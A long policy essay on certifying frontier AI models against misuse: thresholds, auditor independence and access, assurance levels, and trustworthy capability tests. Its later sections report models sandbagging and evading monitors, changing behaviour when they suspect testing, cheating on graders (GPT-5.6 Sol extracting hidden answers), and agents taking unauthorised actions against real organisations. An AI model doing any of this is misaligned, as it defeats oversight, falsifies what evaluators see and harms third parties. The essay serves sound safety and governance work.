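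A 50% success threshold is much easier to audit than a phrase like "meaningful assistance", but the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A model that succeeded 45% of the time would stay below it, yet given five independent attempts, it would succeed at least once in about 95% of cases. The threshold is reasonable for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to whether a patient attacker would eventually get in.

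For biology, METR compares a model with other models. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached a dangerous level. METR's example presumes that any model with similar scores on standard biology tests has reached it too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. This is practical, but it repeats any mistake the three developers made in assessing their models.

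Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young. xAI instead set a numerical limit on its models' rate of dishonesty on the MASK benchmark. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, reports that xAI later replaced the number with general criteria for acceptable risk. A rate on one benchmark is easy to check but covers only a small part of what could go wrong. General criteria can cover more, but an auditor will find it harder to show that a company has broken them.

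### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cyber designations in 2026 show how thresholds work when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it significantly increases existing dangers, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs appropriate security during development and strong safeguards before release. A Critical model needs those safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it.

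On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model in cyber. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It began releasing a restricted version on 3 September.

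The words "cannot rule out" reversed the burden of proof. OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not show that Astra was safe, without waiting for tests to show that it was Critical. The stricter treatment began almost a month before the formal designation. This was the cautious choice, since waiting would have left a possibly Critical model under weaker protection during its development.

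In June, Anthropic reported in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. That judgement can be consistent with the wording of CB-2, which covers novel weapons, so help with known ones does not count towards it. The same finding could plausibly have been enough to cross the older CBRN-4 threshold, which covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes.

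A certifier needs a rule for uncertain results, set in advance, as well as a definition of the threshold. If the threshold is a 50% success rate and tests put a model's rate between 40% and 60%, the rule should determine whether the model counts as above or below the threshold. METR's example adds a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty.

### Who should set the thresholds

The formula estimates how much harm a model might add, but how much harm a society should accept is a political choice that companies now largely make. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among regulatory gaps. Australia announced compulsory protections for frontier AI in November 2026 but has not yet set the thresholds, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security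 Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

The main argument for having the government set thresholds is that companies have a commercial interest in lenient ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked the US Senate in September to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. *Silent Revision* provides some support for this concern. One developer's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research originally covered a model that "can or has been used" this way. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" this way, so a capable model no longer counts until someone uses it for that research. Another developer replaced a promise not to release high-risk models with permission to release them once it had reduced the risk. The second change may be sensible if the safeguards work, but both companies loosened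 their own rules.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy paper from November, proposes a common hazard scale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each requires. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control, but not persuasion. The paper models the scale on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set for laboratories. Its strongest argument is that without a common scale, regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them.

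The analogy is weaker on measurement. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and identify a pathogen, but they have no equally direct way to measure how much a model would help an attacker. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts developers' frameworks with the rules for nuclear plants, whose operators must understand the mechanisms in depth. This gap in understanding is a good reason to distrust the companies' thresholds, but a government scale would depend on the same limited understanding.

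Six months also looks optimistic. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, accepted that governments must ultimately determine the rules. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, points out that the proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. She adds that existing laws and codes share no thresholds that Congress could simply adopt. As a warning, she cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

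The main argument for letting developers set the thresholds is that they have the expertise. Khan notes that the government lacks the model access, up-to-date methods and skilled staff that frontier testing needs, but she also argues that it could acquire them. The shortage is therefore a reason to involve developers in designing tests for now, but not a reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable.

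Anthropic has proposed a division of this kind, in which the law would define the unacceptable harm. Its draft federal bill would let a court block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as its example of a catastrophe. The bill's limit is much lower, but testers would still have to work out which scores indicate a risk of more than 50 casualties.

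Government thresholds would not help outsiders much if they were secret. The White House does not plan to publish its framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests following export controls, which for decades have included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The same split would suit certification, because testers have good reasons to hide dangerous questions, but a certificate is of little use to buyers who cannot find out what level of danger it rules out.

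### Fixed thresholds and changing models

The main objection to writing thresholds into law is that they age quickly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI without fixed limits on model size or computing power, because the frontier moves as models, tools and permissions change. Thresholds based on ability can age too. When METR published its example in August 2025, it noted that companies already at its chemical and biological tier would need a higher one. OpenAI has had a similar problem since September 2026, because Astra is rated Critical, the top of the company's scale, which therefore cannot distinguish it from a more dangerous successor. The EU Code requires that one tier always lie beyond the current model, which would force a company in this position to extend its scale.

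Thresholds can also become too strict. If hospitals fixed the weaknesses that a model could exploit, the same ability would add less expected harm. The old limit might then keep a useful model off the market for little benefit.

Some parts of a threshold go out of date faster than others, so a law can keep the same definition of the harm it is meant to prevent, such as an attack with more than 50 casualties, while experts revise the attacker's assumed tools, the tests and the scores. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework would have NIST write measurable standards and update them regularly, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026).

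Updating the thresholds also carries a risk, because the companies with the most expertise could persuade the standards body to relax them. Khan would require public consultation and a reasoned explanation for each change to binding rules. Those requirements would slow revision, which is a problem when a company's models can go from High to Critical in seven months. An agency could reduce the delay by defining several levels above today's models in advance, so that a sudden jump in capability triggers a rule that already exists.

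## Choosing the auditor and agreeing access

At present, developers largely decide who tests their models and what those auditors may see. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. A developer can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and how much of it becomes public.

### Who could do the work

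Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), already test frontier models. By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI's staff also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online. They first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but further analysis showed that they could, which is a good reason to give auditors plenty of time. A state institute doesn't depend on a developer's fees and can employ people cleared to read secret material. But both institutes work through voluntary agreements, and a government might be tempted to be lenient with an important national company.

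Non-profit evaluators such as METR have a different weakness, which is that a company that dislikes their findings could stop giving them access. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The companies do give it free tokens (the units of text in which developers measure and bill use) and access to models.

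Commercial firms, such as accountants, consultants and security testers, can probably grow faster than charities, but they tend to sell other services to the same clients. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep assurance work strictly separate from consulting, so that an auditor isn't judging its own advice or protecting a larger contract.

No single organisation is likely to have experts in virology, network security and persuasion. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let a lead auditor hire specialists or form a consortium with them. For example, a biosecurity group could test the model's knowledge of pathogens while penetration testers tried to break into the network that holds the weights. The lead auditor would coordinate the audit and take responsibility for all of it, including the specialists' work.

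Some companies also employ internal auditors, who have some independence from the product teams. Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. Internal auditors are still useful because they are present all year and can often see material that a company keeps from outsiders. If they kept full records of each safety test, an outside auditor could check a sample and spend the time saved on harder questions.

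### Who pays and who chooses

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could use that money to hire the auditors.

Financial auditing shows why auditors' conflicts of interest matter. Enron, an American energy company, paid Arthur Andersen to audit its accounts and also bought consulting from the firm. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. The Act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to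 the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. The audited company still pays its auditor, so the reform reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

A contract can specify that payment does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this is insufficient, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh. They also note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, which worries some experts, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. California's proposal that the state might assign auditors would address the problem of companies choosing their own.

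Brundage and colleagues propose further rules:

- The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any they hold.
- People who move between an auditor and a developer, in either direction, should wait through a cooling-off period.
- No single client should provide a large part of an audit firm's income.

The limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client is hard to apply to such a small industry. Other professions often set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would receive 20% of its fees from every client and break the limit each time. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI might need a higher limit. They would also let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, but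 not lead an audit.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. An AAL measures how confident one can be in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the model is, so an audit at a high AAL could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor has black-box access, which means it can send questions and read the answers but can't look inside the model. It tries several versions, reads the model's written reasoning and can switch content classifiers on and off. It relies heavily on what staff tell it about the company. The auditor could report that, in three weeks of testing, it found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber-attack. It could miss abilities that appear only with skilled elicitation,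 the effort to draw out a model's full ability, and would be unlikely to detect deliberate concealment.

An AAL-2 audit provides moderate assurance and takes months. The auditor has grey-box access, which reveals some of the model's workings, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. The auditor can also remove the safeguards, read samples of the company's logs and interview staff in several departments. It examines the company's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it was given is the version customers use.

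At this level, the auditor could report that it reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its own release rules. It can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results. But it assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run.

AAL-3, or high assurance, requires an engagement of several years and white-box access, meaning full access to the internals of every model. The auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and they monitor training and releases continuously. An oversight body receives their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. The auditors could state that the company has done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but they could still be wrong if someone had compromised the monitoring equipment or several parties had colluded.

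AAL-4 offers very high assurance and borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. The auditors assume the company may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect sites without notice, test the hardware for tampering and use logs that reveal any alteration. They could check whether a company had kept to a limit on computing power even if it had tried to evade it, though they could miss a completely new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety.

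Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because the tools are immature. Both of these higher levels depend on compute accounting, which tracks what a company does with its processors so that it can't hide a large training run. This is technically hard to do well. Methods for testing without exposing either side's secrets are also at an early stage. OpenMined tried one with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems outside commercial use. There is also no body that oversees frontier AI auditors as the accounting board oversees financial ones. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

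By a very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the top two levels several million dollars a year. An AAL-1 audit would be a poor choice for a certificate that covers theft of weights, because it provides only weak evidence about the company as a whole.

### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published its terms in some detail, so its agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

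| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Material | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must be told before substantive talks with others |
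| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything it withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The rules on conversations may matter most. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a failed safety test, and Apollo had no documents to prove it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it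 could not tell readers what the engineer had said.

Anthropic's terms are more open, but they have limits too. Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. To reduce leaks, it also separates the embedded team from METR's other staff, including those on other Anthropic projects. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, since a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its examiner or end the supervision.

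METR's access at Anthropic appears closest to AAL-2. It cannot reach AAL-3 because METR lacks access to the architecture and the authority to examine any area it chooses.

### What redaction can remove

In a separate METR project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has under the October terms. The project ran between August and October 2026 and studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

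Anthropic used this right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely but reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that removing it makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risk, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

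His second reason is serious, and the same problem would arise with details of weapons tests. METR partly made up for the omissions by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

The right to redact did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

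For full audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and sometimes the regulator, should receive the unredacted report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would infer that the withheld information was unfavourable, as financial auditors already can, so the company would gain less from hiding bad news.

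### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

OpenAI says its assessors' access covers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with engineers. The scope varies by assessor. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developer intended, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR will choose its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

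Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for an auditor to have a client that might buy it.

Critics mostly object that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)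 adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself supported part of the criticism when it acknowledged, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can obtain official statements about what they learn informally. The point about standards is fair, and Anthropic has said the same, but OpenAI could have worked from METR's request a month earlier that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

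The dispute sharpened because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI rejects that reading. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said that it was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Boise State Public Radio's report includes no explanation from OpenAI for the dismissals, and the timing alone does not show that the employees were dismissed for their views on outside access.

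### Alignment gets more attention than misuse

Most evaluators with such broad access are not checking whether models help with weapons, though a buyer could easily assume they are. OpenAI says that its first assessments concern alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use". These safeguards control what the models themselves might do inside the company, but a misuse certificate depends on the safeguards that stop customers from misusing the models. None of the four agreements, as OpenAI describes them, covers CBRN weapons, cyber-attacks by users or theft of weights.

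METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader, because it lets METR publish on risks, incidents and company practices in general. The agreement still seems to focus mainly on alignment, since Anthropic told its staff to treat the evaluators like colleagues who work on alignment risk.

Of the engagements the two companies announced this autumn, SecureBio's comes closest to a test for catastrophic misuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The review can find weak reasoning or missing evidence, but it does not include new tests of the model or cover radiological and nuclear weapons. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, so it needs the company's approval to publish, unlike evaluators in the other two tiers. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access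 and freedom after the review.

Accenture's work could prove more relevant. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This list describes methods more than dangers, so the work could cover help with weapons or cyber-attacks, but it may not.

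OpenAI has arranged outside tests for misuse separately. Outside teams examined whether GPT-5 could help plan laboratory work and how well it could carry out cyber-attacks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. CAISI has also tested OpenAI's models in both areas. A certifier could combine these results with the alignment work, but would still have to arrange its own checks on persuasion and the security of the weights.

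### People, money and security clearance

The teams are small for the amount of material. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

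Money is probably a smaller obstacle. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, though METR also has to fund its research. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

Funding alone won't quickly produce more people who understand frontier models and have no stake in them. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the experts own shares in AI companies. Anthropic requires METR's embedded team to work apart from METR's other staff, which protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to move people between projects. The more developers demand this separation, the more auditors the industry will need.

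Auditors also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator with notes on several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target, so a certifier should check the auditor's security as well as the developer's.

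CBRN testing further reduces the number of qualified auditors, because some of the knowledge it requires is secret. Export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and Brundage and colleagues list a model's answers on nuclear technology among the material that may need legal protection. They mention security clearances only for AAL-4, but even a much simpler test of nuclear knowledge might need cleared staff to write the questions and judge the answers. A lead auditor without clearance could leave that part to a government institute, but the auditor would then have to take responsibility for a conclusion based partly on evidence it was not allowed to read.

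## Running capability tests whose low scores can be trusted

A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Auditors who certify a model against misuse depend heavily on low scores to show that its abilities fall below a danger threshold, so they have to rule out other likely reasons for a low score. They also have to check high scores. Solving a hard problem honestly demonstrates ability, but a model can sometimes reach the right answer without the skill that the test should measure.

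### Refusals

A refusal scores zero even if the model could have answered correctly, so auditors measure ability with a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse.

However, removing the refusals can damage the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), describes an OpenAI model that scored better on two such tests with its safeguards than without them. The extra training that stops a model from refusing may also reduce its skill. An auditor with access to both versions can test each and use the higher score.

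Some refusals are hard to spot because the model gives a vague or incomplete answer instead of openly declining. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, therefore recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs as well as counting scores.

Testing without safeguards is also risky. The UK's AISI switches off some safety filters and gives models access to the open internet to see what they can do. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test on 28 July 2026 and found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Cutting off the internet would make such tests safer but would also remove a tool that a real attacker would have.

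### Weak elicitation

A tester who asks each question once, with no tools and little time for reasoning, will probably underestimate a model. A better test might give the model a search engine, software for running programs, several attempts at each task, and further training on similar problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which individual techniques of this kind raised a model's scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models.

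Testers usually find the best set-up by trial and error, which can produce a misleadingly high score. If they try 50 wordings of the instructions and report the best result, that result partly reflects luck. The International Network suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning. With 100 questions, at most about 30 are left for the certificate's score, so the score from a small test can be very imprecise.

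No auditor can try everything, so a low score is meaningful only alongside the test's budget. Under STREAM, a developer gets full credit for describing its elicitation only if the description includes the limits on computing and reasoning time, among other details. Readers can then compare the test's budget with the resources of the attacker in the threat model. If a model failed a task after $1,000 of computing, that would be weak evidence that it would also fail for a criminal group that could spend $100,000.

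Time is often the main constraint on testing. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. A low score from such a short test would be weak evidence that the model lacked an ability, even if the testers were highly skilled.

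### Testing the wrong version

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release, so an auditor may have tested a weaker version than customers receive. STREAM requires a model report to identify the versions tested and state whether any was identical to the released one. If none was, the developer should estimate the difference in ability. An auditor can check more directly by rerunning a random sample of the tests on the final version, then repeating the whole set if the scores rise by more than chance would explain.

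Even the right model can perform badly if the company running it has compressed its weights to save computing power or limits how much text it can read at once. The International Network advises testers to compare a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do so because someone trained it to fail certain tests, or because it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions. Better tools and longer test runs may not help then, so testers have tried other checks.

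One check, which doctors use in neuropsychology to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems, looks for scores below chance. Someone guessing should get about 25 out of 100 four-choice questions right. A score of 10 or lower would happen by luck only about once in 7,000 tests, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in certain positions and did not avoid the correct ones, so the check is unlikely to catch models of this kind. A cleverer model could defeat it by guessing at random.

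Another check is to add small random changes to the weights, which should normally make a model slightly worse. But *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the changes improved the scores of models that researchers had prompted or trained to underperform, presumably by disrupting whatever was suppressing the ability. An auditor can use this method only if it can alter the weights or have the developer do so.

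*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested how well methods for detecting sandbagging work when the auditors don't know the answer. One team trained five models per game, some of which underperformed on particular tests, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Further training on correct examples recovered the hidden ability, but it also improved some honest models. Improvement after such training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging, but the training is still a good way to find out what a model can do, which is what matters most for a certificate.

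The problem is no longer confined to specially trained models. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This weakens the argument that the monitors would have noticed if Astra had underperformed in its actual safety tests, though it does not mean that Astra did so.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw a rise from 20% to 80% across the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting only cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. The figures come from different models and tests, so they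 don't show which company's models are more aware.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell, when asked, whether a transcript comes from a test. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and had 12 models classify them. Their main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

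These scores could be too high or too low. A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested if no one asks. The researchers also found that 11.25% of the variation in ratings of ordinary transcripts depended on which model had written them, when ideally none would. They developed a partial correction. They also chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another.

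Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it notices. Li and colleagues note that models without step-by-step reasoning mention it less than 1% of the time, but may still notice. Transluce found in August that models behaved slightly differently depending on who they thought was asking, and gave AI company staff more cautious answers on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do.

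Auditors can make tests look more like ordinary work, or give a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the scores. With access to the model's internals, they can also weaken the signals linked to evaluation awareness. Several studies cited by Li and colleagues found that changing these signals altered safety-related behaviour. If a model solved many more of the dangerous tasks after such a change, an auditor should not trust the original low score.

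### Leaked answers, cheating and faulty tasks

A misleadingly high score can lead to needless restrictions on a useful model. It can also hide a real change, because nobody can tell whether the next model has improved or just found more shortcuts.

The answers to public tests often end up in training data, so a model may remember a solution it could not have worked out. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the old software flaws in one of its cyber tests, so it built a new version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. New questions also stop being reliable once they leak. The US standards agency NIST keeps its test data private in a voluntary programme called AITE. However, Defense One (2026) reports that the programme's first tasks involve images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which leaves most misuse risks untested.

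Agents can also look up answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman, who searched old test records at CAISI, distinguish this from exploiting flaws in the scoring. In at least 4.8% of the successful-looking runs on one CAISI cyber test, the agent crashed the target server instead of exploiting a particular weakness, and the automatic grader accepted the crash as a success. On two other tests, the rates for each kind of cheating were between 0.1% and 0.3%. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed some cases.

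AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found attempts to cheat in every model it examined. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that training methods matter too. When AISI asked the models about these attempts, they described them as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a result.

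Some of these problems come from the tests themselves. AISI once set a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to get round the problem that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Faulty tasks can also lower scores. McCaslin and colleagues mention graders that reject correct answers given in unexpected units. Auditors should have independent experts check the answers, and should try each task themselves before giving it to a model.

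For most subjects, an auditor can discount a run in which the model cheated. In a cyber test, though, an agent that breaks into the grading system has shown a skill an attacker could use. The auditor should leave that run out of the score but report it as evidence of ability.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three results

METR (2026) ran into the scoring problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks, which would take a person from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then calculates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

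GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
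| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

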